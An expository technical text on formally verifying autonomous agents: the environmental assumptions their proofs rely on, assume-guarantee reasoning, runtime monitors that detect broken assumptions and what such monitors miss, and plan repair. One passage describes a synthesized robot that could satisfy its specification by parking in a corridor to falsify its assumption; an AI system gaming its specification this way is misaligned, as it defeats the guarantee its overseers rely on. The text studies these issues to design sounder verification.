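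The second assumption is doubtful for a different reason. Ferrando and colleagues justify it by saying that a car must have accelerated to reach the speed limit. But the assumption as written mentions only the driver's acceleration, and the agent has a plan for accelerating by itself. A driver might switch on the cruise control at 50 miles per hour and then leave the pedals alone while the agent brings the car up to 70. The structured model excludes this case, although the agent was built to handle it.

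The original agent also passed verification in the unstructured model, so the second assumption cannot have caused verification to miss a violation of this requirement. It could do so for another agent, and a monitor built from it would raise an alarm on an ordinary drive. A better assumption would be that either the driver or the agent has accelerated. Ferrando and colleagues' language for writing assumptions can express each of these conditions but cannot join them with "or".

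### Theorems that state their conditions

Ferrando and colleagues build their assumptions into the environment model. Verifiers can instead write an assumption into the theorem itself, which *Practical Verification* recommends because readers can then see what the proof relies on without inspecting the model's code. The theorem about the robot that lifts rubble off survivors has this form:

□(I free ⇒ ◇B clear) ⇒ (B message ⇒ ◇B free)

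The part before the main arrow is the assumption that if the robot intends to free someone, it will eventually believe the rubble is clear. If the person is under a slab too heavy for the robot to move, this assumption is false and the theorem does not guarantee the part after the arrow.

The theorem also fails to rule out a faulty robot that forms the intention to free someone, drives to the spot and never lifts any rubble. On runs where the rubble stays put, the assumption is false, so the theorem still holds. On other runs, the model randomly generates the percept that the rubble is clear and the robot goes on to free the person, so the theorem holds there too. The verifiers could catch this fault by attaching the assumption to the action instead of the intention: whenever the robot lifts rubble, it eventually believes that the rubble is clear. On a run where the robot never lifts anything,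 this assumption is true but the person stays trapped, so the proof would fail.

Assumptions can also turn a result about beliefs into one about the world. Model checking showed that if the robot searching a collapsed building never believes it detects a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. *Practical Verification* adds three assumptions: the robot detects a person if and only if they are in the same square, it is always in the square it believes it is in, and the person does not move. It follows that the robot eventually finds the person. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because a survivor could crawl from an unsearched square into one the robot has already searched.

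The satellite that holds its own orbit shows what verifiers can do when the condition they want is unreasonable. They can't prove that it stays on its path, because something outside the agent's control, such as gas venting from a broken fuel line, may push it off. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster instead prove that whenever the satellite believes it has left its path, it eventually intends to return:

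□(B ¬on_path ⇒ ◇I on_path)

Whether the satellite notices that it has left is a question about its sensors, and engineers have to answer it separately. Between them, Fisher, Dennis and Webster and *Practical Verification* report several results about such satellites, under different conditions:

| What the verifiers assume or allow | What they can prove |
|---|---|
| Planning succeeds, every plan leads to the position, and no thruster breaks | The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position |
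| Every plan leads to the position and no thruster breaks, but planning may fail | It eventually believes it is in position, or it never believes it has a plan |
| Planning succeeds, but thrusters may break | It eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken |
| Thrusters may break beyond repair | Eventually it always believes it is on its path, or it has told ground control about a problem |

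The last result guarantees little about the orbit, but an operator might value it most because it still applies when things go wrong.

A failed proof can be useful too. Fisher, Dennis and Webster tried to prove that, under suitable conditions, the satellite always eventually gets back onto its path. The proof failed, and one of the bugs it exposed involved a satellite recovering from a burst fuel line. If a message arrived during the recovery telling it to go elsewhere, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to move to two places at once. When a proof fails, verifiers have to decide whether the program is wrong or an assumption is missing. Here they could have assumed that no orders arrive during a repair, but that would have removed this failure from the search without fixing the bug in the satellite.

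### Kinds of assumption

The assumptions so far concern sensors, the effects of actions, other agents and the order of events. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags and grouped the tags into four categories. The examples here can be matched to their categories roughly as follows:

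| Kind of assumption | Example | Nearest category | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The robot detects a person if and only if they share a square | Interface and estimation | 8.5% |
| Effects of actions | Opening the mast always works | Physical | 18.7% |
| Other agents | The driver accelerates only when it is safe | External constraints | 19.0% |
| The model itself | Percepts change only when the agent acts | Modelling | 53.8% |

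Li and colleagues have no separate category for the order of events. Their closest tag covers timing and scheduling, which they count as physical. They also recorded which features a formal language would need to express each assumption. Temporal logic, the usual way to describe the order of events, made up only 3% of these features.

Li and colleagues found that the papers they surveyed relied on assumptions about perception less often for safety guarantees than for guarantees of feasibility or performance, even though missed obstacles and misread lanes can make a system unsafe. They suspect that many papers take accurate sensing for granted. A 2021 paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, which they single out as an exception, assumes a limit on how many measurements can go missing within any window of a given length. Li and colleagues caution that authors may leave out assumptions for lack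 of space, and that published papers may not reflect what engineers do with deployed systems.

Many safety guarantees in the survey also held only if the system started within a stated range of conditions. The cruise-control requirement is similarly limited because it does not constrain a car that never believes it is safe.

Li and colleagues express the role of an assumption in one formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

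Here m is the model, x is the data and other material used in the design, w is the real system, and e is its environment. The symbol u stands for all four together, and ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model satisfies the guarantee Ĝ and the assumption A is true of u, then the real system satisfies the corresponding guarantee G. For the modified cruise control, the model satisfied Ĝ but A was false, so we could not conclude that the real car satisfied G.

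By their definition, it must be possible to both satisfy and falsify an assumption. "The environment behaves reasonably" fails the second test because no observation could contradict it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies the same idea to agent assumptions in its instructions for writing game-playing programs. Each rule in a program comes with the conditions it relies on, such as how fast things move or what an action costs, and each condition has a check that runs at every step. The instructions warn that an assumption never contradicted in a changed game "tells you nothing", and that a check should return no answer when in doubt instead of always returning "true".

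### Combining separate proofs

Assume-guarantee reasoning builds a proof about a whole system from proofs about its components, using the fact that one component's assumption can be another's guarantee. Each component has a contract (A, G), under which it must satisfy the guarantee G if its environment satisfies the assumption A. In *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023), A and G are temporal-logic formulas, and a system can fulfil the contract exactly when it can fulfil the formula A ⇒ G.

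*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) gives the basic rule for two components, M₁ and M₂, with ∥ for "running together with":

1. M₁ ∥ A satisfies the requirement.
2. Everything M₂ can do, A can also do.
3. Therefore M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies the requirement.

The assumption A is a simplified stand-in for M₂. If M₁ is the modified cruise control and M₂ is a real driver, then A is a driver who accelerates only when it is safe. Step 1 succeeds, but step 2 fails because real drivers sometimes accelerate when it is unsafe.

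The paper proves that the rule is sound for communicating programs, meaning that the conclusion is true whenever both premises are. It also proves that the rule is complete for these programs, meaning that some suitable A exists whenever the whole system satisfies the requirement. Completeness doesn't guarantee an easier check, because A can be M₂ itself. Verifiers need an A that is much simpler than M₂ but still allows everything M₂ might do.

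Someone also has to establish that each assumption holds. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) gives a toy example of a resource manager, a component that can abort its part of a shared transaction. The component provably keeps the system consistent if no resource manager ever aborts. The paper makes this assumption only for demonstration, and the result does not apply to systems where resource managers do abort.

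Dennis gives two more realistic cases in the keynote *Verifying autonomous systems*. The first is a vehicle platoon, a line of cars that automatically follow each other behind a human driver. AJPF established that a car never starts to join the platoon unless it believes the leader has confirmed. A second checker, which handles timing, established that a car receives the leader's confirmation only after the car in the platoon has opened a gap. To conclude that no car starts to join before there is a gap, we must also assume that a car never believes it has a confirmation it did not receive, because the first result is about what a car believes and the second is about what it receives.

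Dennis's second case is a rescue rover with separate modules for vision, heat sensing and route planning, along with two agents. One agent chooses where to go next. Its contract guarantees that it picks the charging point if the rover needs to recharge, and otherwise the position with the strongest heat signal. From the contracts, the verifiers proved that if every available route is too long for the battery, the rover eventually plans a route to the charger unless no such route exists. The contract covers any set of positions, but AJPF had checked the agent only for a few specific ones. Dennis points out this gap, which is not visible in the final theorem.

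### Proofs that are true of any system

An implication is true whenever its first part is false. If no environment could satisfy A, every system fulfils the contract A ⇒ G, including one that does nothing. For example, the assumptions for the Mars rover include that it never perceives its mast as both open and closed. Suppose a verifier also wrote, by mistake, that the command to open the mast leads to both percepts. No run in which the rover opens its mast would then fit the assumptions, so any claim about what it does afterwards would be true. A verifier can guard against this by trying to prove something known to be false. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions probably contradict each other.

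A system may be able to break an assumption that its environment can satisfy. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) discusses this problem for controllers generated automatically from a specification. Suppose a robot must deliver parcels provided the corridor keeps becoming clear. It could meet this specification by parking in the corridor, which makes the assumption false and removes its obligation to deliver anything. The paper proposes that a system should help the environment fulfil the assumptions where possible, and keep trying to meet its guarantees even when it can't be sure of succeeding.

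Other work restricts the assumptions themselves. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) studies "ensurable" assumptions, which the environment can always keep true whatever the controller does. For example, "the corridor keeps becoming clear" is not ensurable if the robot can block the corridor. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes automatic checks for superfluous assumptions and for situations in which the system could make its assumptions false.

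Circular reasoning is a danger when each component assumes what the other guarantees, but whether it causes a problem depends on the kind of promise. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) divides assumptions into conditions that hold at the start, conditions that always hold, and events that keep happening. Two robots can safely promise "I will not hit you as long as you have not hit me". If neither has hit the other at the start, and each keeps its promise for one more step whenever there has been no collision so far, they never collide.

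Promises about events that must eventually happen do not work this way. Suppose two robots meet in a doorway and each promises to move eventually if the other does. If both stand still forever, neither has broken its promise, so the promises do not guarantee that either robot moves. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes two responses. Stark gave a proof rule for sets of "eventually" promises without circular dependencies, and McMillan later gave one that allows circular reasoning. The paper constructs specifications in which such promises can depend on each other, but not circularly. In the doorway example, one robot would have to promise to move first, whatever the other does.

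### Is it enough to verify choices?

Fisher, Dennis and Webster verify only an agent's choices, and leave the accuracy of its beliefs to a separate analysis. They argue that deliberate danger deserves special attention because few safeguards can protect people from a "vindictive" robot. Verifying choices can rule out this kind of danger even when nobody can predict the effects of every action. It also helps investigators after an accident. If they know that the agent never chooses what it believes is unsafe, they can look for the fault in its beliefs or hardware.

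Luckcuck and colleagues note that AJPF checks the agent before it runs, so checking does not slow it down. They add that engineers could translate the verified properties into ordinary language, so that people without a background in logic could judge whether these are the right requirements.

Others object that the method covers the easier half of the problem. Dinh and Holvoet argue that most verification of agents either checks internal reasoning and ignores where the agent will operate, or handles only one type of environment, such as a grid. They propose verifying a robot's decisions against explicit assumptions about its surroundings. Li and colleagues found a shortage of perception assumptions, which supports this objection because an agent with a bad detector can make sound decisions and still hit someone.

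*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) includes "false assumption" among the ways agents built on large language models fail on long tasks. An agent may treat a pattern from past experience as universally true, or rely on a software function that does not exist. It commits to the assumption early and then takes intermediate results as confirmation, so it drifts from its real environment while "remaining internally consistent". A check that only compared the agent's choices with its beliefs would miss the error.

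None of these works measures how much harm comes from false beliefs and how much from bad choices, so the claim that verifying choices misses the main source of harm is plausible but unproven. The cruise control example also blurs the distinction, because the modified agent could let the car crash without having any false beliefs. It could correctly believe that conditions were unsafe and that the driver was accelerating, and still not brake because its program gave way to the driver. The method is meant to catch such faults in an agent's choices, but it missed this one because the structured model relied on a false assumption about drivers.

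The unstructured model revealed the fault, so the strongest version of Fisher, Dennis and Webster's approach is to verify the agent's choices against every possible combination of percepts. This works for an agent with four percepts, but for the Mars rover, which has eight, the only completed proof relies on assumptions about the environment. Engineers who use that proof still have to find out whether the mast can jam.

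## How can a broken assumption be caught while the agent runs?

Engineers cannot show before launch that a rover's mast will never jam on Mars. If a proof assumes that it won't, they can use a runtime monitor to check that assumption during the mission. The monitor has to check the same assumptions that the proof relies on. If one person writes the proof's environment model and another writes the monitor, the model and the monitor can easily contain different assumptions.

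### One description, two uses

Ferrando and colleagues avoid this problem by generating both from one description. The verifier lists the agent's percepts and actions, then adds constraints in a small language that reads much like English. It has three kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | What it requires | Example from the Mars rover |
|---|---|---|
| When | One percept is present only while another is present (or absent) | The mast is reported open only when it is not reported closed |
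| Before | One percept or action comes earlier than another percept | The wheels report that they are ready before any movement is complete |
| Cause | An action always produces (or removes) a percept | The command to open the mast leads to the percept that it is open |

A compiler turns the description into a trace expression, a formula that defines the permitted sequences of events. An event is an action by the agent, or the appearance or disappearance of a percept.

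Another program builds AJPF's environment model from the trace expression. The model contains every combination of percepts that satisfies the "when" constraints. Each time the agent needs new percepts, AJPF tries all of these combinations except those the other constraints rule out at that point. If the agent's last action should have caused a percept, AJPF skips the combinations without that percept. If one percept has to come before another, AJPF skips combinations with the later percept until the earlier one has appeared.

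Once the agent passes verification, the monitor uses the same trace expression to check real events as they happen. In the first version of the method, from 2018, verifiers had to write trace expressions by hand. People without a background in formal verification found this difficult, so Ferrando and colleagues added the constraint language.

### Stepping through a trace expression

One of the assumptions about the cruise control was that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. Its trace expression is equivalent to these three equations:

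S₀ = (+safe : S₁) ∨ (−safe : S₀) ∨ (−driver : S₀)

S₁ = (+driver : S₂) ∨ (−driver : S₁) ∨ (+safe : S₁) ∨ (−safe : S₀)

S₂ = (−driver : S₁) ∨ (+driver : S₂) ∨ (+safe : S₂)

Here "+safe" means that the percept "it is safe to accelerate" appears, and "−safe" means that it disappears. "Driver" is the percept that the driver is accelerating. The colon means "and then", and ∨ means "or". In S₀ neither percept is present, in S₁ only "safe" is, and in S₂ both are. A monitor that starts in S₀ might process these events:

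| Event | State before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +safe | S₀ | Allowed, moves to S₁ |
| +driver | S₁ | Allowed, moves to S₂ |
| −driver | S₂ | Allowed, moves to S₁ |
| +driver | S₁ | Allowed, moves to S₂ |
| −safe | S₂ | Alarm, because S₂ has no option for this event |

This driver pressed the accelerator while it was safe, and then perhaps another car pulled in ahead. The monitor raises an alarm before the driver has time to react, because the assumption requires drivers to lift their foot *before* conditions become unsafe. On a real road, drivers would break this assumption all the time without being reckless.

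The example also shows that the proof and the monitor may not match exactly. In the proof, percepts arrive in sets, so "safe" and "driver" can disappear together without breaking the constraint. The monitor receives one event at a time. If both percepts disappear together and "−safe" reaches the monitor first, the monitor raises an alarm even though the proof allows this case. Ferrando and colleagues had not yet proved that their generated models behave as the trace expressions specify, and they list this as future work.

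Trace expressions can also describe patterns that the usual temporal logic cannot, such as a rover dropping off exactly as many soil samples as it collected. Checking this requires counting up to a number that nobody knows in advance. The constraint language does not support such patterns yet, and a model checker could handle them only approximately.

### The rover with the jammed mast

The simulated Curiosity rover patrols four waypoints, called a, b, c and d. It waits until its wheels, mast and arm report that they are ready, and then it turns and raises the mast, which carries a camera. Each time a movement is complete, it starts the next part of the patrol. At some points it also opens or closes the mast and the arm, to imitate taking pictures and handling soil. One of the requirements was:

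□((B patrol_a ∧ B mast_open ∧ B arm_closed) ⇒ ◇(B patrol_b ∧ B mast_closed ∧ B arm_open))

Whenever the rover believes it is patrolling *a* with its mast open and arm closed, it must eventually believe it is patrolling *b* with its mast closed and arm open.

The description has nine constraints. Three "before" constraints require the wheels, mast and arm to be ready before any movement is complete. Two "when" constraints prevent the mast or the arm from being reported open and closed at once, which reduces the 256 combinations of percepts to 144. Under four "cause" constraints, every command to open or close the mast or arm works. AJPF ran out of memory without these constraints, but with them it proved the requirement in under a minute.

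Ferrando and colleagues then made the mast fail in the simulator. The rover sent the command to open it but never received the percept that the mast was open. After that command, the trace expression permits no further action until the percept arrives, so the monitor reported a violation at the rover's next action.

The monitor took an average of 0.68 milliseconds per event for the rover and about 0.5 milliseconds for the cruise control, on a PC with an Intel Core i7 processor. It added almost nothing to memory use. The time per event stayed level over runs of up to 500 events, because these trace expressions never grow as the monitor works through them. A spacecraft's computer would probably be slower, but the time per event should not increase over a long mission.

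### What the monitor can miss

The monitor has no information about the world except the percepts and actions it receives. If a faulty sensor reported that the jammed mast was open, the monitor would raise no alarm. If the mast worked but its sensor did not, the monitor would raise the same alarm as for a jam.

The alarm may also come too late or never. The monitor detected the jam only because the rover did something else next. A rover that waited for the mast before acting again could wait forever without triggering an alarm, because the constraint has no deadline. Ferrando and colleagues mention an extension of trace expressions that handles time, which could be used to add a deadline.

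In general, a monitor cannot show that an assumption is false if it only says that something will eventually happen. For example, the proof about the robot that lifts rubble off survivors assumed that the rubble would eventually be clear. However long the robot has been working, the rubble might still be clear later. Engineers can instead monitor a stronger assumption, such as that the rubble will be clear within an hour.

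A proof can also rely on assumptions missing from the description, such as AJPF's assumption that percepts never change while the agent is reasoning. The trace expression lets percepts change at any time, so the monitor reports no violation when this assumption fails. The monitor can check only the expectations that somebody wrote down, which limits Ferrando and colleagues' claim that "the real system is holding to our expectations" as long as the monitor finds no violation.

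An alarm shows only that the proof no longer applies. Ferrando and colleagues leave open how to tell dangerous violations from harmless ones.

### Faults that no sensor reports

*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that partly makes up for missing sensors by using an assumption about how a system behaves to work out what it cannot observe. The monitor gives one of four verdicts on a requirement: satisfied, violated, unknown or "out-of-model". An out-of-model verdict means that the observations contradict the assumption.

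One of their examples is a conveyor belt that stops at stations where machines work on an item. Each task normally takes 8 to 10 units of time. A permanent fault shortens this to between 7 and 9 units, and no sensor reports the fault. The timestamps are imprecise too. Suppose the monitor receives these events:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| First task starts | 1 |
| First task stops | Between 8 and 10 |
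| Second task starts | Between 10 and 12 |
| Second task stops | Between 16 and 18 |

The first task took between 7 and 9 time units, which is possible with or without the fault. Without the fault, the first task would have stopped at 9 or later. The belt takes time to move the item on, so the second task would have started at 11 or later and stopped at 19 or later. It had stopped by 18, so the belt must be faulty. In 1,000 simulated runs of a faulty belt, the monitor found the fault after two events in 93 runs and after 77 events in the slowest run.

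An assumption can also produce earlier warnings. In another test, ten events had to occur within 675 units of time, and the monitor could assume that consecutive events were always 50 to 100 units apart. With this assumption, it reached a verdict before the last event in 522 of 1,000 runs, compared with 33 without it.

An early verdict can be wrong if the assumption is false. The monitor might report that the deadline will be met, and then one gap might last 200 units. The monitor would then change its verdict to "out-of-model", but someone may already have relied on the first one. Cimatti and colleagues generated the runs in both tests from the assumptions, so the tests do not show how well the monitor works when an assumption fails.

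### What must a neural network get right?

In all these examples, people wrote the assumptions. This is hard when the percepts come from a neural network that interprets camera images, because nobody knows in advance which of its mistakes matter. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to derive the assumption automatically. Its example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

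The method has four main steps:

1. Combine the controller with a model of how the aircraft moves. Leave out the camera and the network, so that the estimates can be anything.
2. Mark every state in which the aircraft breaks a requirement as a failure.
3. Work backwards, and also mark any state from which a failure can follow whatever the network estimates next.
4. Remove the sequences of estimates that could lead to a failure. Those that remain form the assumption.

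The result is the *weakest* assumption, meaning it rules out only networks that could let the aircraft break a requirement. The simplest version has three bands for position and three for direction, so the network has nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and pointing further right, three of the nine are acceptable because they all make the controller turn left, even though one of them wrongly places the aircraft near the centre line. Engineers can test a network against rules like this without requiring every estimate to be exact.

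The full assumption refers to the aircraft's true position, which is unknown during operation, so Păsăreanu and colleagues derive a stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates and use it as a runtime monitor. In effect, the monitor calculates where the aircraft must be from its starting position and the commands it has received. The monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft model. When position is divided into 101 bands, it has 301 states instead of 92,709, and generating it took 82 seconds.

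Unlike the rover's monitor, this monitor can detect dangerous estimates without information about whether they are true. However, it relies on the starting position and the model of the aircraft's movement. If the taxiway were icy, the aircraft might not be where the monitor and the proof place it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues checked a model of the monitored system and confirmed that it met both requirements. They also estimated how often the network would break the assumption, using its error rates on 11,108 images. For both networks they tried, the probability of a violation approached 1 as the aircraft taxied for longer. The proof covers the aircraft only until a violation occurs, so a long enough journey will almost certainly need another safeguard.

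### Combining monitors into one measure of confidence

Often a monitor cannot tell for certain whether an assumption is broken and can only estimate how likely it is to be true. A proof may also rely on several assumptions. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) verify the system under stated assumptions, build a monitor that estimates the probability of each one, and combine the estimates into a single level of confidence that the proof applies.

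The monitors need to be calibrated, so that when one reports 80% confidence, the assumption is true about 80% of the time. The simplest way to estimate the chance that two assumptions are both true is to multiply their probabilities. If each has a 90% chance of being true, this gives 81%. The actual chance is 90% if the two assumptions only ever fail together, and 80% if they never do, so multiplying can give a figure that is too low or slightly too high.

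Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural network controllers. One was an underpowered car that must reach the top of a hill in time, and the other was an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. In some runs, they made the hill steeper than the proof assumed or jammed one of the vehicle's fins. The table gives the chance that a monitor reports higher confidence when the system will stay safe than when it won't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

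| Source of confidence | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| The two multiplied | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The Bayesian combination did very well on the underwater vehicle, but it has to learn from data that record both monitors and both assumptions together. Multiplying doesn't require such data, so engineers can develop each monitor separately.

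Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the combined confidence can be from the true chance of staying safe. On average, the error is at most

e₁ + e₂ + e₃

Here e₁ limits how often the real system stays safe when it behaves in ways the model doesn't cover, and e₂ limits how often the model stays safe when the assumptions are broken. The last term, e₃, is the average error of the combined confidence as an estimate of whether the assumptions are true. If e₂ is large, many violations are harmless, so low confidence is a poor sign of danger. Ruchkin and colleagues chose assumptions whose violation was usually harmful. When these were false, the car succeeded only 18% of the time, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time.

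Ruchkin and colleagues also tried to make the monitors more cautious. This worked for the underwater vehicle, but one of the car's monitors became more overconfident in cases where its confidence was already at least 90%. They therefore suggest treating the confidence level as an early warning rather than "a final arbiter of safety".

### What to do after an alarm

If a monitor raises an alarm during testing, engineers can correct the assumption and repeat the proof. In service, the response has to be immediate. With fail-safe control, a simpler backup controller can take over and bring the system to a safe state, for instance by stopping it. A monitor can also block an action before it takes effect. For example, run-time rules can block a language-model agent's tool calls.

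A backup controller has to take over while the system can still reach a safe state, and it must not rely on the assumption that has just failed. It may also conflict with other design decisions. For the cruise control that crashed in the simulator, the obvious fail-safe is to brake when the driver accelerates in unsafe conditions, but the designers had changed the program so that it would not overrule the driver.

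Stopping leaves the task unfinished, so another option is to repair the plan. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, describe a robot that does this by itself. It is not a BDI agent. A computer derives its plan from a specification, and the plan is guaranteed to meet the requirements if the assumptions are true. After every step, a monitor compares the situation before and after with the assumptions. If one of them is broken, the system responds as follows:

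1. It interrupts the robot's current action and relaxes the broken assumption so that it permits what has just happened.
2. It tries to derive a new plan from the robot's current position.
3. If no plan exists, it searches for new skills by randomly changing where existing skills start and end. A motion planner checks whether the robot can physically carry them out.
4. It derives a plan that uses the new skills, and the robot continues.

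Meng and Kress-Gazit tested this on a real robot that carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. The specification assumed that obstacles stay still, and that the cup is filled and emptied only at the right tables. They broke these assumptions three times in one run:

| What happened | How the robot recovered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moved a stone to the spot where the robot was going to put a block | It put the block somewhere else | 17.5 seconds |
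| The cup became empty on the way to the assembly table | It learned a route back to the loading table | 12.5 seconds |
| Someone moved a cone into the robot's path | It learned new routes around the cone | 98 seconds |

In such cases, earlier work by Wong and colleagues required the user to add an assumption that the obstacle keeps moving out of the way, and the robot would wait until it did. With the newer method, the robot can finish its task even if the obstacle never moves.

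The relaxed assumption still permits only the exact change that the monitor observed, with every other object where it was at the time. If the stone later moves somewhere else, the robot will probably have to stop and repair its plan again.

Meng and Kress-Gazit also describe violations that their method cannot repair. New skills do not help if the robot's motors or navigation cannot carry them out reliably. The method cannot help either if the violation has already put the robot in a forbidden state, for example when an obstacle moves into the aisle where the robot is standing. Even where a repair is possible, it may take too long. A robot holding a cup can safely stand still for 98 seconds while it waits for a repair, but a car on a motorway would first need a fail-safe controller to get it off the road.

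## What if the agent's goals or plans change after it has been verified?

The robot that carries a cup between tables finished its run on routes that nobody had examined beforehand. A BDI agent that repairs its own plans raises the same issue, because a proof about the old plans does not automatically apply to the new ones. How much of the proof survives depends on what has changed:

| What changes | What survives | What to check again |
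|---|---|---|
| Goals, under fixed plans | The whole proof | Nothing, unless the goal comes from an event that the environment model left out |
| Plans | Results about other components and the environment | Every requirement on the agent that the new plan could affect |
| The ranking of goals or values | Results that don't depend on the ranking | Whether the agent follows the new ranking, and whether the ranking leads to acceptable choices |
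| A retrained component | The proof about the agent's choices, if it allowed for any percepts | The component's accuracy, and any verification assumption about it |

An agent's goals change during normal operation. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) point out in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* that most BDI agents only select among plans that someone wrote in advance. Goals are part of the program's state, so a model checker tracks them as the agent adopts them and gives them up. Verification also covers a new order from an operator if the environment model lets that order arrive at any moment, as it did for the satellite repairing a burst fuel line.

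Other changes require engineers to redo some of the work. According to *Verifying autonomous systems*, if they learn more about the environment, they need to revise only the environmental assumptions that they combine with the proof about the agent. If they change the agent, they have to model and check it again.

### Repairing a plan

A robot's plan for getting from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1 relies on the agent assumption that the move command will take it there. To make such assumptions explicit, *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* proposes that the agent keep a "self-model" with a description of each action, such as:

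{at(0)} move(0, 1) {−at(0), +at(1)}

The part before the action gives its pre-condition, which is that the robot must be at waypoint 0. The part after it gives the post-conditions, which are that the robot should no longer be at waypoint 0 and should be at waypoint 1. Post-conditions can also limit time or energy, so the agent can detect that a route has become much slower. If an action fails once, the agent may try again. If it keeps failing, the agent marks it first as suspect and then as deprecated, and looks for a replacement.

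The proposal was a research plan, and its draft algorithm compares the post-conditions with the world while the action is still under way. Read literally, the algorithm would count a rover halfway to its waypoint as having already failed. In *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues built a working version in Gwendolen that waits until the action has finished. The agent records each result in a log of fixed length, so that occasional failures over a long period don't add up. When an action has failed too often in the recent log, the agent uses the failures to work out a new description of the action.

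In one example, a robot patrols waypoints 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an obstacle blocks the way from 0 to 1. The log records one success for move(0, 1), then four failures. In the first two failures, the robot steered around the obstacle and ended up at waypoint 3. In the last two, it could not get through and finished back at waypoint 0. The agent weights the failures from 1 to 4, with the newest weighted most. "Ends at waypoint 3" scores 1 + 2 = 3 and "nothing changes" scores 3 + 4 = 7, so the agent now describes move(0, 1) as having no effect. An automated planner can then replace that move with a route from 0 to 3 to 1.

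The patching method comes from *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents* (Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher, 2019), which requires the new steps to achieve the plan's original post-conditions whenever its original pre-conditions are true. For example, suppose a Mars rover has a plan to collect a rock sample, drive to another waypoint and transmit the data. If the direct route is blocked, the rover can drive through an extra waypoint, because the plan still ends with the data transmitted. This guarantee assumes that every action works as described and that nothing else changes the environment in the meantime.

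The guarantee covers only what the plan achieves, not what happens on the way. If the rover believes the extra waypoint is unsafe, the repaired plan still delivers the data but breaks the requirement never to go to such places. Verifiers therefore have to recheck any requirement that must hold throughout the plan. Cardoso and colleagues suggest doing this while the robot is offline, such as at night, when a rover's solar panels cannot charge it. Some of the satellite checks took over an hour, which is practical for a parked rover but not for a car in traffic. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* suggests that full re-verification may be unnecessary when a new action achieves what the old one did, but leaves the exact conditions to later research. Those conditions would have to exclude cases like the unsafe waypoint, where the plan achieves the same result but breaks a requirement.

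AJPF can check a repaired plan because the plan and the new action description are still explicit rules and facts, but it cannot check the learning method that produced the description. The new proof therefore has an extra verification assumption, that the new description is accurate, and the evidence for this may be only a few log entries. The proposal also assumes that all reports reaching the agent are correct. If the position sensor were faulty, the agent might rewrite the description of an action that still worked and replace a good plan. The proposal warns against learning from failure where failure is dangerous, as with drones, and recommends a controlled stop instead.

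### Choosing the least bad plan

When an agent requests new plans in an emergency, every plan it receives may be bad in some way. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, verified how an agent chooses between such plans. Their agent flies an unmanned aircraft and has an ethical policy that ranks concerns by how bad it is to violate them. It normally uses plans that the researchers assume are acceptable. If none of these applies, or the one it tried fails, it requests alternatives from a separate planner, which labels each with the concerns it might violate.

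Suppose the aircraft is low on fuel and has to land. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper on the same agent by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, gives three of the landing sites below, with ranks for what each one puts at risk. A higher rank means a worse violation. The 2016 version adds the empty field.

| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
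| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (5 − 1 = 4), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |

Critical infrastructure has rank 4, one below people. The agent compares two plans by the highest-ranked concern each one puts at risk. If these have the same rank, it prefers the plan with fewer concerns at that rank, and if the plans are still tied, it moves down to the next rank. The agent chooses the empty field if it is available. Otherwise, the field with people is the worst option, because only that site has a concern at rank 5. The road and the field with power lines tie at rank 4, but only the field with power lines also has a concern at rank 3, so the agent lands on the road.

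AJPF checked the landing decision for every combination of available sites, and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on a road only if there is no empty field. In the earlier paper, the verifiers also checked a scenario in which another aircraft keeps flying straight at the agent's. One of the four requirements was:

□(B concern(collision) ⇒ B others_violate(collision))

If the agent chooses a plan that risks hitting another aircraft, it believes every other plan it hasn't yet tried carries the same risk. Checking each requirement took 21 to 25 seconds and involved 54 states.

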